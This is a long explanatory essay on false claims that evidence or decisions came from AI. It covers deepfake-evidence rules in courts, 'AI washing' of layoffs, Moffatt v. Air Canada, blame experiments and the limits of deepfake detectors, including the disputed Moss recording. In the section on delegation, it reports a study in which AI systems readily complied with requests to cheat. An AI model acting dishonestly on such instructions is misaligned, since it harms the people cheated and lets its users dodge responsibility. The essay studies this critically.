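Delfino would go further and take the question of authenticity away from the jury. In *Deepfakes on Trial* (2023), she called for expanding the trial judge's role as gatekeeper, the person who decides what evidence jurors may hear. If the judge found the voicemail genuine, the boss's lawyer couldn't then argue to the jury that AI might have made it.

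This would help the worker more than the other proposals, because she would have to win the argument about cloning only once. She might spend as much on the hearing, but she wouldn't need an expert again at trial. But a mistake would do more harm. If a judge wrongly accepted a forged voicemail, the boss could no longer try to persuade the jury that it was fake. That would be especially serious in a criminal trial, where the defendant is entitled to have jurors decide whether the prosecution has proved its case.

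Delfino's handout shows why she might want to limit what lawyers can tell jurors. It advises lawyers who suspect a deepfake to "build the jury's skepticism about your opponent's evidence". They can ask whether a witness has ever altered a video, owns an app for altering recordings or stands to gain if the recording is authentic. These are sensible questions to ask a forger, but they would also work against the honest worker, who stands to gain $50,000 and may well have a photo-editing app on her phone.

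### Penalties for lawyers

In *The Deepfake Defense* (2024), Delfino wrote about "lying lawyers", her term for lawyers who use the existence of deepfakes to attack evidence they have no good reason to doubt. In her handout, she calls on judges, bar regulators and legislators to deal with the ethical questions.

Mitchell points to an existing limit, the American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.1, which requires a lawyer's arguments to have a basis in law and fact. She also suggests that judges issue standing orders, which are general instructions for every case before them. Such an order could provide for a hearing whenever someone alleges a deepfake and forbid lawyers from making baseless claims of AI manipulation to the jury.

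Judges can also intervene when a lawyer suggests without good reason that evidence is fake. Furman cites *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), in which a defence lawyer told jurors, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". A federal judge in New York overturned the judgment the defence had won. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court upheld a trial judge's refusal to let the defence demonstrate how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the case. The judge in Guy Reffitt's trial could have stopped his lawyer's questions about deepfakes on similar grounds, but chose not to.

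The voicemail case shows the limits of punishing lawyers. If the boss's lawyer has no reason to suspect cloning, a warning under Rule 3.1 may end the matter at no cost to the worker. But if the boss privately tells his lawyer that he never left the message, the lawyer has a reason to raise the issue and is not acting in bad faith. Criminal defence lawyers have even more freedom, because Rule 3.1 lets them make the prosecution prove every element of its case.

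A penalty for the boss himself would be more useful. Suppose his lie would save him $15,000 in a settlement. If the judge would make him pay the other side's $15,000 expert bill when caught, lying stops being worthwhile once his chance of being caught exceeds one half. Courts should impose this penalty only when they find that someone knowingly lied. Otherwise, people whose voices really had been cloned might be afraid to object.

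Repayment comes too late for a poor litigant, who needs the money before the hearing. In *Deepfake Evidence Battles May Exacerbate Justice Inequities* (2025), Delfino warns that fights over deepfakes could make the justice system more unequal. An expert would cost the worker 30 percent of the most she could win, and she would have to pay even if she lost. None of the proposals solves this problem, although requiring the boss to offer some evidence first should at least spare her the cost of answering unsupported claims.

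### A threshold for the International Criminal Court

The problem is harder for the International Criminal Court, because the accused has a right not to bear "any reversal of the burden of proof or any onus of rebuttal". In a November 2026 paper, Dashti considers how the court's judges should treat "synthetic doubt", the objection that a digital item may be the work of AI. The court has not yet ruled on a fully developed objection of this kind.

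Dashti proposes three stages. The side offering a piece of evidence first explains where it came from and how investigators preserved it, in more detail if it is central to the case. The objector must then give a specific reason to doubt it. Finally, the judges respond in proportion to that doubt. They might hear an expert, give the evidence less weight or order the side offering it to hand over the original. In exceptional cases, they could exclude it.

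A statement that "videos can be deepfaked" fails at the second stage. Dashti would accept a missing original, inconsistent metadata, a visible anomaly or a detector alert about a particular part of the file. An unsupported screenshot of a detector's score would not be enough, nor would the mere lack of signed provenance records. The objector doesn't have to prove that anyone faked the item. If the prosecution holds the original, judges should consider letting the defence inspect it before rejecting an objection as too vague.

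To show that this is compatible with the rights of the accused, Dashti compares it with the court's rule on alibis. A defendant who plans to use an alibi must tell the prosecution in advance, but the prosecution still has to prove guilt. Similarly, a defendant whose objection fails at the second stage can still argue that the evidence deserves little weight.

This threshold is lower than the one in draft Rule 901(c), because the objector has to point to a reason rather than present evidence of fabrication. It should therefore be fairer to a poor defendant facing an actual deepfake, but it is also easier for a liar to meet, particularly when the evidence comes from a war. As Dashti acknowledges, messaging apps can strip metadata and platforms may delete originals, so a guilty commander could often find a specific fault in a genuine video. Much then depends on whether judges keep the third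 stage short when witnesses or satellite images support the video.

The boss in the voicemail case might do worse under Dashti's test than under the American draft. He doesn't identify anything wrong with the file or its history in his oath, and the worker still has the original message. If she had kept only a copy with no metadata, he would have a specific objection, and she might have to produce the phone records or find an expert.

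### What rule-makers have done

No new federal rule on deepfakes was in force at the end of 2026. The Advisory Committee considered an earlier draft of Rule 901(c) in November 2024, according to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*. The explanatory note in the committee's papers referred only to audio and video (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2024). The 2026 version also covers text, so it would apply to someone who blames AI for a message they wrote.

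By May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules had worked on the subject at six meetings and had "prepared, but not approved" the rule (*Meeting Agenda*, 2026). Furman, the committee's chair, reports that members saw too few cases to justify an amendment yet but wanted to keep a draft ready because technology changes faster than the rules can. Any proposal the committee approves must then go through the judiciary's Standing Committee, the Judicial Conference, the Supreme Court and Congress.

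Proposed Rule 707 concerns evidence that everyone knows a machine produced. It would apply the reliability tests for expert testimony to an AI system's output when a party presents it without an expert. The committee published it for comment in August 2025 and received more than 70 written responses, according to Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause*. Many commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule to refer to "artificial intelligence" and ordinarily require an expert, but decided not to publish the new version yet.

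Rule 707 could affect how the two sides argued about the voicemail's authenticity at trial, though it wouldn't decide the question. Neither side could easily show jurors a detector's score without paying an expert to explain it. That would keep out unreliable scores, but it would also deprive the worker of a cheap way to answer the boss.

The committee planned an October 2026 symposium on whether either rule was necessary, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. International Business Times UK reported that OpenAI and Meta warned that month that deepfakes could cause problems for American courts. But Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that by early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. The obstacles included the burden on lawyers, the slow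 pace of rulemaking and disagreement about how to define AI.

States write their own rules of evidence and don't have to wait for the federal committee. The Utah Supreme Court's advisory committee was already drafting its own Rules 707 and 901 in January 2025 (Utah Supreme Court Advisory Committee on the Rules of Evidence, *URE Committee Agenda and materials*, 2025). Iowa's Supreme Court has dealt with the problem in a ruling under existing law. Outside the United States, Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has prepared draft rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reported that the text was due in November.

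## Blaming AI for human decisions

The boss in the voicemail case denied his own words. Suppose instead that he admits firing the warehouse worker but says the company's staffing software picked her. The dispute is then over who or what decided to fire her, and his excuse could mean any of three things.

He could mean that the software, not a person, chose her. If he picked her himself, that is a false AI claim. He could mean that the software ranked her last and he followed its advice. That may well be true, but he could have rejected the advice, so he is still responsible for dismissing her. Or he could mean that AI can now do her work, so the company had to let her go. This explains why he made the decision without denying that he made it, so it isn't strictly a false AI claim. It can still be untrue and shift blame just as well.

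### Job cuts attributed to AI

Companies often give the third explanation when they announce layoffs. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed employees find new work, counts the reasons American employers give. According to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026), employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21 percent of the total. They had cited it for 54,694 in the same period of 2025.

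The monthly figures are very uneven. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) gives the count up to July, and CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts November's at 20,992. That leaves fewer than 9,000 for August, September and October together. These swings can't reflect the pace at which software replaces people. The count follows announcements, and a few large companies can dominate a month. Some announcements also concern cuts planned years ahead. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, according to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*.

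Job cuts of all kinds fell by 41 percent over the same period. More than half of that fall came from government, where cuts dropped by 92 percent after an exceptional 2025, so the totals provide little evidence about whether companies are blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. As Human Resources Director points out, Challenger's count records the reasons employers give and doesn't independently measure what caused each cut.

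Employers who cite AI for layoffs may mean that it lets fewer people do the work, or that they want to spend the savings on it. When Jack Dorsey cut 4,000 jobs at the payments company Block in February 2026, he said that a smaller team using its tools "can do more and do it better". The software company Atlassian said that cutting 1,600 roles would "self-fund further investment in AI". A Financial Times article in the Irish Times (2026) quotes both statements and adds that many of the companies making cuts are software firms whose shares fell in an AI-driven sell-off. AI contributed to the layoffs in all these cases, but only Dorsey said that it let fewer people do the work.

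Many companies also cut jobs before the software is ready. Built In's *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it ‘AI Washing’?* cites a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 60 percent said they had reduced headcount in anticipation of AI. Only 2 percent had made large reductions because of AI they had put to use.

### The charge of "AI washing"

Critics call this "AI washing", but definitions vary. Fortune (2026) defines it as falsely attributing job cuts to AI. The research firm Forrester, quoted by Built In, defines it as "attributing financially motivated cuts to future AI implementation". A company that cuts jobs because it sincerely expects AI to replace its call centre next year could meet Forrester's definition but not Fortune's.

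OpenAI's Sam Altman told an interviewer in February 2026 that some companies were "blaming AI for layoffs that they would otherwise do", but that AI was displacing other workers. He said he didn't know the proportions. His claim that companies were blaming AI is somewhat more credible because OpenAI benefits when people believe that AI can do their jobs.

According to Fortune (2026), the consultancy Oxford Economics suspected in January that some firms were trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story", because investors would rather hear about AI than about overhiring. Companies may also blame AI to avoid more awkward explanations, such as tariffs. Human Resources Director's *US firms accused of ‘AI‑washing’ job cuts* reports that employers cited AI for more than 54,000 layoffs in 2025 and tariffs for fewer than 8,000, a gap that economists found hard to believe.

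Investors don't reliably reward the explanation. The Financial Times found that fewer than half of the layoff announcements that cited AI in the past year lifted the share price the next day. Over 30 trading days, the companies did almost 10 percent worse than the Nasdaq index. Executives may still have expected the tactic to work. Many of these companies were already in trouble, which could explain both the layoffs and the falling shares.

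Sceptics also point to national statistics. Oxford Economics argued that productivity should be accelerating if machines were replacing many workers, but it wasn't. In July, weekly first-time claims for American unemployment benefit fell to their lowest level since 1969. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-data company Lightcast, said "we are not seeing" mass replacement in the data.

This is good evidence against a wave of AI unemployment by the summer of 2026, but weak evidence that companies are lying. About 160 million people work in the United States, so 142,393 jobs are less than 0.1 percent of the total. Every one of those attributions could be true without visibly changing national figures. A February survey in which American and European executives expected AI to reduce headcount by only 0.7 percent over three years is also weak evidence of lying. A cut of that size across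 the whole American workforce would be about 1.1 million jobs, five times as many as employers have attributed to AI since Challenger began counting in 2023.

Evidence about particular groups of workers is more useful, and some of it supports the companies' claims. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, and that AI may be reducing demand for young office workers. Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, believes AI is already replacing customer service staff and cites the 4,000 support jobs cut by the software company Salesforce. But a company that hires fewer graduates isn't necessarily justified in blaming AI for dismissing experienced staff. Lisa Simon, chief economist at the workforce-data company Revelio Labs, thinks AI is helping to slow hiring but doesn't find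 the big layoff announcements credible.

The survey of executives is the best support for the charge because executives make the decisions. If so few have made large cuts because of AI that already works, many announcements that credit AI must be based on hopes for AI or budget concerns. Whether a company is being dishonest depends on how plainly it discloses those reasons.

### Why one company is hard to catch

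Suppose a company cuts 1,000 jobs and says AI made this necessary. Weak sales would have forced it to cut 700 anyway, and new AI software let it cut another 300. Its statement is partly true, but nobody can observe how many jobs it would have cut without AI, and the company itself may not know. Hiring people back a year later wouldn't prove the company was dishonest, because it may have overestimated the software.

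Official forms could help by making companies go on record. Since 2025, New York has asked employers who file notice of a mass layoff whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. Those who tick the box must name the technology, as The National Law Review explains. HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) reports that none of the more than 160 companies that had filed by February 2026, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, had ticked the box.

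If AI had contributed to only one in fifty of those companies' layoffs, the chance of 160 honest companies all leaving the box empty would be about 4 percent. So either AI was very rarely involved in New York or some companies concealed it, and the form can't show which. A company has reasons to exaggerate AI's role to investors but play it down to a labour department, because unions and politicians may criticise its answer. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer quoted by Giella, says the checkbox will be little more than a formality without clear guidance on what counts.

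California will require more detail in layoff notices from July 2027. A company whose layoffs result "in whole or in substantial part" from AI must list the job functions it will automate, according to CalMatters' summary of the bill. Legislators wrote this to stop employers from hiding AI's role, but it could also expose those who exaggerate it. If an employer claims that software will process invoices, the people who used to process them can say whether it does. The law has limited force because it leaves the existing penalties unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. The bill summary lists them as at most $500 a day.

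Employees may be the best witnesses. David Shargel, a lawyer quoted by Bracewell (2026), says they tend to know how much their employer uses AI, and warns of serious repercussions if regulators think a company has misled investors. A former Oracle strategist told the Financial Times that the company had pressed staff to use AI and was training something that would replace them. Her account is evidence that Oracle was trying to automate its staff's work, but one employee can't know whether it succeeded for all 21,000 jobs it cut.

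National statistics and surveys can suggest that AI washing is common, but they don't identify which companies are doing it. A regulator would need a more specific contradiction, such as a company telling investors that AI now handles a department's work when its internal reports show that the project failed.

### When the machine really did it

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline blamed its chatbot for an error the chatbot had in fact made, and still lost. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot on Air Canada's website said that travellers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought flights to Toronto and back for C$1,630.36 and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel, as stated on a page the chatbot had linked to in its answer.

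Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but argued that the airline wasn't liable for them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the decision of a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, Rivers (2024) called this "a remarkable submission" that amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Customers had no reason to check one part of it against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

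If a company is responsible for words its AI produced, falsely blaming AI won't excuse it. If an airline employee typed the wrong advice and blamed the chatbot, the airline would owe the same money. The lie could still help the employee keep their job while the airline complained to the chatbot's supplier. Goldfarb says that American courts are letting some claims against suppliers of hiring software proceed, but that employers are still responsible for the outcome.

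The small-claims ruling concerned information given to a customer, and it doesn't bind other courts. It also doesn't show how much ordinary people blame someone who let a machine decide.

### Do people punish delegators less?

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports an experiment with 149 participants at a German university in 2019. Each participant had five minutes to solve ten logic puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's pay. The delegate was another person in the room for 76 participants and an algorithm for the other 73. The researchers had programmed the algorithm to make as many mistakes as the people did.

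The computer picked one of the ten answers at random, and the other participant earned extra money only if that answer was correct. Participants also judged whoever had made this choice on their behalf. Without knowing what that person had chosen, they stated how much they would add to or take from the person's pay in each possible case, up to 40 units (10 units were worth one euro).

| Outcome and available delegate | Average reward for using own work | Average reward for delegating | Difference |
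| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad, person | 7.29 | 8.26 | 0.97 |
| Bad, machine | 8.53 | 12.96 | 4.43 |
| Good, person | 20.28 | 20.94 | 0.66 |
| Good, machine | 23.78 | 27.00 | 3.22 |

After a bad outcome, people who had delegated to a machine received 4.43 units more than people who had done the work themselves, a statistically significant difference. People who had delegated to another person did not receive significantly more. Feier and colleagues conclude that decision-makers can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people.

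The results don't fully support that conclusion. One result can be significant and another not, even when the difference between them isn't significant, and the paper doesn't report a direct test of that difference. Its figures imply that delegating to a machine had an advantage of about 3.5 units over delegating to a person, with a margin of error of roughly 5 units, so the difference could easily be due to chance. People also gave 3.22 units more to those who delegated to a machine when the outcome was good. That difference wasn't significant, but it was nearly as large as the one after a bad outcome, so participants may have approved of using the machine whatever the outcome.

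The gain was small too, at 44 euro cents, and even participants who caused a bad outcome themselves received a reward on average. Of the participants offered the algorithm, 56 percent delegated to it, compared with 46 percent of those offered a person, and this difference wasn't significant either.

The paper reviews earlier studies, which had mixed results. People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated by age, race or gender than when a human did, and they put less blame on humans who supervised an AI than on members of all-human teams. But another experiment found no significant difference in how responsible people felt when they shared a decision with a machine instead of a person. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish has warned of the opposite danger, that humans become "moral crumple zones" who take the blame for accidents they couldn't control.

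In the German experiment, people really did delegate, and they chose to before they knew the result. A boss who invents the delegation afterwards benefits only if others believe him, and he risks a further penalty for lying. An experiment on false claims would have to let some participants make the decision themselves and then say that the machine had made it, with a known chance that the others would find out.

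More recent research suggests that people can also try to avoid blame by having AI act dishonestly for them. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* compared how people and AI systems respond when someone asks them to cheat. The AI systems overwhelmingly complied with requests to cheat fully. Human agents were much more likely to refuse and act honestly, even though complying would have earned them more. The experiment didn't measure blame, but it shows why "the AI did it" can be true and still misleading. If a boss tells software to find a reason to dismiss a worker who reported an injury, it will probably find one, but the boss made the decision when he wrote the instruction.

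### Records of who decided

The warehouse worker's lawyer should therefore ask for the instruction as well as the result. A useful system log shows when the software ran, who ran it, what data and instructions it received and what it produced. An approval trail shows who accepted or changed the output. Dated drafts and emails can show what people had decided beforehand. If the boss emailed a colleague on March 3 that he was going to fire the worker, and the software first ranked the staff on March 10, the software didn't make the decision.

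The records can also show whether the software gave advice or made the decision automatically. If the software recommended dismissing twelve employees and the company dismissed a different twelve, someone changed the list. If a manager approved all twelve dismissals within seconds, the software may have made the decision in practice, but the manager still chose to let it do so.

A missing log is sometimes strong evidence that someone is lying. Suppose the staffing software records 99 percent of its runs. The chance that no record exists is 1 percent if the boss used the software, as he claims, and 100 percent if he didn't. The missing record therefore has a likelihood ratio of 100 in favour of his having lied. If he instead says he used a chatbot on his own phone and has since deleted the conversation, as 40 percent of honest users might also have done, the ratio is only 2.5.

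The company usually controls these records and may not want to produce them. In *Moffatt*, Air Canada gave no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so Rivers drew an "adverse inference", assuming that the missing evidence would not have helped the airline. A tribunal could do the same to a company that blames its software but fails, without a good explanation, to produce the log. Goldfarb would go further and have a person make the final decision on every dismissal and write down the reason. An employer could then truthfully say that AI had decided only if it had broken this rule, and it would have to explain why no person had made the decision.

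The relevant records for testing whether AI made a layoff necessary are those that show what executives knew at the time, such as board papers, budgets and figures for how much work the software was handling. Decision logs are less useful, because everyone agrees that executives ordered the layoff. If a company announced in March that AI had replaced its support staff, but the software answered only 5 percent of customers' questions that month, the announcement was false. If its board papers included a forecast of 80 percent by December, the company could have truthfully said that it expected AI to replace the staff.

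## Can forensic analysis refute a false AI claim?

A company's logs may show whether a manager or software made a decision, but a leaked recording seldom comes with comparable evidence. When the person on it says it is fake, reporters often send the file to a forensic analyst, who looks for traces that AI or editing tends to leave. Finding none does not establish that the person said the words, and this distinction was central to a dispute in Michigan.

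### The Moss recording

In November 2025 a Reddit user posted a 25-second audio clip of a man identified as Jeremy Moss, a Democratic state senator in Michigan who was running for Congress. The speaker says that the entire purpose of his campaign is to ensure continued American support for Israel, and that for American Jews the United States "is not our homeland". Few people heard the clip until July 2026, when Aisha Farooqi, Moss's opponent in the Democratic primary, posted it on X. Farooqi later said she could not share anything about where the clip came from, according to *The mystery behind an audio clip that helped upend a Senate race* (Goodwin, Washington Post, 2026).

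In August, Moss, who is Jewish, called the clip "political disinformation" and said it contained "things I never did and never would say", according to Jewish Insider's *Michigan Dem nominee Jeremy Moss denounces ‘disinformation’ peddling dual loyalty tropes* (2026). He later told the Detroit News that it was "either stitched and edited together or just a complete fabrication". He did not mention AI in these statements, although cloning is now the easiest way to fabricate a voice. It is also unclear what he was denying. One political group had added captions in which the speaker says that Israel uses the United States as a "pawn", but those words cannot be heard in the clip. Moss's Republican opponent suggested that the denials might refer to those captions.

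The Post asked two specialists to examine the audio. Hany Farid ran it through a model built by his company, GetReal Security, and found no evidence that AI had generated it. He said it did not sound spliced and its metadata suggested it was recorded on an iPhone. Henk van Ess, an investigator, said the commercial detector Hive had not flagged the clip and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs had told him its tool had not made the clip.

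Neither man could authenticate the recording. They had not compared the voice with Moss's, and nobody had established who made the recording or what the speaker said before and after those 25 seconds. *Michigan Congressional Candidate Says Viral Clip of His Voice Is a ‘Fabrication’* (Monnin, 2026) also found the origin unclear. Moss's spokesperson did not answer when the Post asked whether Moss denied making particular statements in the clip.

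The case is disputed and remained so through the election. On November 4, a Detroit News story carried by The Jerusalem Post as *Jewish Democrat Jeremy Moss wins Michigan House seat in US midterm election* still described the clip only as one that Moss called fake. Moss won easily, but in a Democratic stronghold, so his victory is poor evidence of what voters believed about the audio.

### What a clean result is worth

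A detector learns from thousands of labelled examples how synthetic files tend to differ from genuine ones. It gives each new file a score and flags the file as fake if the score passes a threshold.

Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of real clips. It then passes 95 percent of real clips and 10 percent of fakes, so a pass gives a likelihood ratio of 9.5 in favour of the clip being real. Someone who thought the clip equally likely to be real or fake should now be about 90 percent sure it is real. But if the forger used a new generator and the detector catches only 60 percent of its output, the ratio falls to 95 divided by 40, or about 2.4, and the same person should be only about 70 percent sure. The analyst usually doesn't know which generator a forger would have used, so can't know which of these figures applies.

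Real detectors vary even more than this. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) reproduces the October 2026 results of a test run by Podonos, which keeps the correct answers secret from participating companies. The test uses 4,524 short English clips, half of them real. The ratios below follow from the published error rates.

| Voice detector | Fakes caught | Real speech wrongly flagged | Ratio for "real" after a clean result | Ratio for "fake" after a flag |
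| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| deetech.ai | 99.6% | 0.4% | about 250 | about 250 |
| Resemble DETECT-3B Omni | 98.6% | 2.5% | 70 | 39 |
| Pindrop | 96.3% | 6.2% | 25 | 16 |
| Hive | 69.5% | 2.4% | 3.2 | 29 |
| Reality Defender | 96.4% | 53.7% | 13 | 1.8 |

Hive rarely flags genuine recordings as AI-generated, so its flags deserve attention. But it did not flag the Moss recording, and it fails to flag almost a third of fakes. By these figures, someone who thought the recording was 50 percent likely to be real should raise that to about 76 percent after van Ess's test, if the only alternative is an AI clone.

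The best detector in the test made only three errors, but Selvarajan and his co-authors work for Neural Defend, the company that sells it. Podonos did the scoring, which makes the result more credible. However, Podonos lets companies see their results before deciding whether to publish them, so some poor scores may be missing. The real clips came from standard collections of clear speech, and the average clip lasted under five seconds. Podonos has prepared versions that imitate phone calls but has published no results for them. A phone recording of a man talking in a room, copied across social media, could be much harder to classify.

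### Detectors outside the laboratory

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?*, report that video detectors with about 99 percent accuracy on a standard laboratory collection were 68.2 percent accurate on real-world deepfakes. Many of the laboratory fakes were made with old software. Clips on TikTok or YouTube also carry subtitles, stickers, watermarks and beauty filters, which can cover the traces that a detector relies on or alter a genuine face.

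Commercial detectors do better than free ones, but *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a test in which none reached 90 percent accuracy on deepfakes that people shared on social media in 2024. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes much of detectors' apparent progress to picking up on incidental features of the test files without learning to recognise forgery.

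Detectors struggle most with fakes from the newest generators. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven recent video generators to make 2,420 clips of people speaking in public, and matched them with 271 real clips. They then tested nine detectors trained on older fakes. Each detector's score is how often it rated a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real clip, so guessing would score 50 percent. The best detector scored 69.7 percent on the new clips, and one that had scored 94.3 percent on an earlier collection fell to 49.8 percent.

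Some results were worse than guessing. On clips from the generator Grok Imagine, one detector scored 13.6 percent, meaning it rated the real video more likely to be fake than the generated one about 86 percent of the time. Someone could use such a detector to cast doubt on a genuine speech.

Shykula and colleagues found that newer training material can fix much of this. After they retrained the best detector on clips from a single new generator, it scored at least 93 percent on three commercial generators that were not in its training data. But it scored only 70 percent on a fourth, and retraining it on a different generator's clips made it slightly worse overall. An analyst with an up-to-date detector may therefore have good evidence about some generators and almost none about others.

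### How a wrong flag becomes an alibi

If a detector misses a fake, an innocent person's truthful denial looks like a lie. Wrongly flagging a real clip helps a guilty person deny it. The detector discussed earlier catches 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of real clips. A flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of 18 in favour of a fake, so someone who began 50 percent sure that the clip was fake should now be about 95 percent sure. One in twenty guilty politicians would benefit from such a flag even though the clip was real.

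A politician can run a real recording through several detectors and publish only the most helpful result. If ten detectors each wrongly flag 5 percent of real clips and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags the recording is about 40 percent. The true figure is probably lower, because detectors often learn from the same examples and make the same mistakes. A single attempt would usually be enough with a tool that wrongly flags more than half of real speech, as Reality Defender's did in the Podonos test.

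Chatbots offer the same opportunity to people who don't know about forensic detectors. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 detectors and chatbots on 100 difficult images, 21 of them authentic photographs. The chatbot GLM-5.2 called all 21 fake, along with about 90 percent of the actual fakes, so its verdict of "fake" was no evidence that an image was fake.

| System | Fakes caught (of 79) | Real photographs called fake (of 21) |
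| --- | --- | --- |
| Reality Defender | 84% | 2 |
| Gemini | 52% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35% | 0 |
| Hive | 30% | 0 |
| OpenAI's GPT | 23% | 2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 90% | 21 |
| An open-source detector, dima806 | 100% | 19 |

The open-source detector in the last row was still 81 percent accurate overall, but only because most of the images were fake. A program that always answered "fake" would have scored 79 percent. Reality Defender made far fewer false accusations here than in the speech test, so a company's record on one kind of file is a poor guide to its record on another. The counts are also small, and even a system with no false alarms on 21 photographs could have an actual false-alarm rate as high as 13 percent. Deshmukh and colleagues chose difficult images, so the catch rates are lower than a user would see on ordinary ones.

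Newsrooms can make cherry-picking harder by choosing their detectors before they test a disputed file and publishing every result, including those that find no sign of AI. They should also ask for each tool's false alarm rate on similar files. If a politician produces a screenshot of one detector flagging a recording as AI-generated, reporters can run the same tool on undisputed recordings of that politician. If it flags those too, the screenshot does not support the politician's claim.

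### What people can see and hear

Most people who come across a disputed clip judge it without seeing a detector's result. Shykula and colleagues also tested volunteers, mostly from technical universities, on silent five-second clips. The volunteers caught 52.6 percent of the new AI videos and wrongly called 24 percent of the real ones fake. A viewer's judgment that a video is real therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 1.6 (76 divided by 47.4). The volunteers apparently couldn't distinguish real videos from those made by one generator, which animated a still frame from a genuine video. They called 25.2 percent of its clips fake, almost the same rate as for real videos.

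Listeners have become more suspicious of genuine speech. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people who played an online game, and compared them with results from the same game in 2021. Accuracy on fakes barely changed, from 72.9 to 71.2 percent, but accuracy on real recordings fell from 72.7 to 64.1 percent. Players in the newer study therefore called more than a third of real recordings fake.

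This is some of the best evidence for the view that false AI claims are a growing threat, because that view predicts rising doubt about authentic recordings. But the 2026 game took some of its real clips from newer collections, and if those clips sounded stranger, part of the drop would not reflect a loss of trust. The players were also volunteers who knew they were trying to spot fakes.

The pattern isn't the same everywhere either. *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (Frank, Herbert and colleagues, 2023), based on a 2022 survey of 3,002 people in the United States, Germany and China, found that most participants were guessing and leaned towards calling AI material human-made. The volunteers who watched the 2026 videos still leaned that way, calling about 62 percent of the clips real when half were. For now, the growth in suspicion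 is clearer for voices than for video.

Poor quality can make people doubt a recording even if no AI was involved. In a 2023 experiment, researchers added a faint moving copy of the picture to a genuine educational video, and viewers found it less credible (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, *Is Seeing Believing?*, 2026). Secret recordings and doorbell footage are often blurred or noisy, which gives the people in them an advantage even before they blame AI.

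### Whose voice it is

A voice comparison tests how closely the voice in a disputed recording matches a particular person's, which an AI detector does not. Software converts each recording to a list of numbers describing the voice, then measures how similar the two lists are. The analyst needs undisputed recordings of the person, preferably made in similar conditions, and must know how often two recordings of the same speaker are that similar and how often recordings of different speakers are.

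As with the tapes of Jim Fouts, a voice match can make a human mimic unlikely but can't rule out a good clone. A clear mismatch can be more useful, because it supports the person who denies the words. After audio circulated in which Vice President JD Vance apparently criticised Elon Musk, Farid said the voice "does not match Vance", though his team had not done a full biometric analysis, according to DW's *Fact check*. Good clones will fail this test less often over time. DW describes speech-to-speech software, which turns one person's speech into another's voice. An actor can supply the pauses and emphasis that older clones lacked.

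Moss has spent years in public life, so an analyst should have plenty of his speech to compare. If the voice didn't match, his denial would be much more believable. If it did, a mimic would be unlikely, but the recording could still be a clone or an edit of his real words.

### What the file can reveal

Metadata can record the device, the time and sometimes the software that saved a file. It is most useful when an analyst has the original, as Ed Primeau did with the first Fouts tape. Platforms often remove it, and forgers can rewrite it. A forger could also play cloned speech through a loudspeaker and record it on an iPhone. The metadata would then be genuine, and the room's echo and noise might hide traces of AI from a detector. So the iPhone metadata in the Moss clip makes a careless forgery less likely but doesn't rule out a careful one.

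Editing leaves different traces. If someone joins words from two speeches, the background noise or echo may change abruptly at the join, and the pitch may rise or fall in the wrong place. A detector can easily miss this because every word is real human speech. Moss's suggestion that someone had "stitched" the clip together therefore called for Farid's listening rather than Hive's detector. Farid heard no splices, which is fairly good evidence against a crude edit, though heavy compression can hide a join.

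No examination of those 25 seconds can recover what came before or after them, and cutting off the beginning and end of a conversation leaves no join to detect. The speaker might have been describing someone else's opinion or have qualified the remark a moment later. If such a cut reversed the meaning, the recording would not be authentic in the sense used here, even if Moss had said every word.

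### Asking the company that might have made it

An AI company can sometimes check whether a file came from its own product by comparing it with stored output, running a detector trained on its own voices or looking for a watermark. If ElevenLabs had found the Moss clip among its output, that would have nearly proved the clip was fake. Its actual answer rules out much less, because a forger could have used many other tools. Müller and Choong used fakes from 138 voice systems, including models that people can download and run at home without any company keeping a record.

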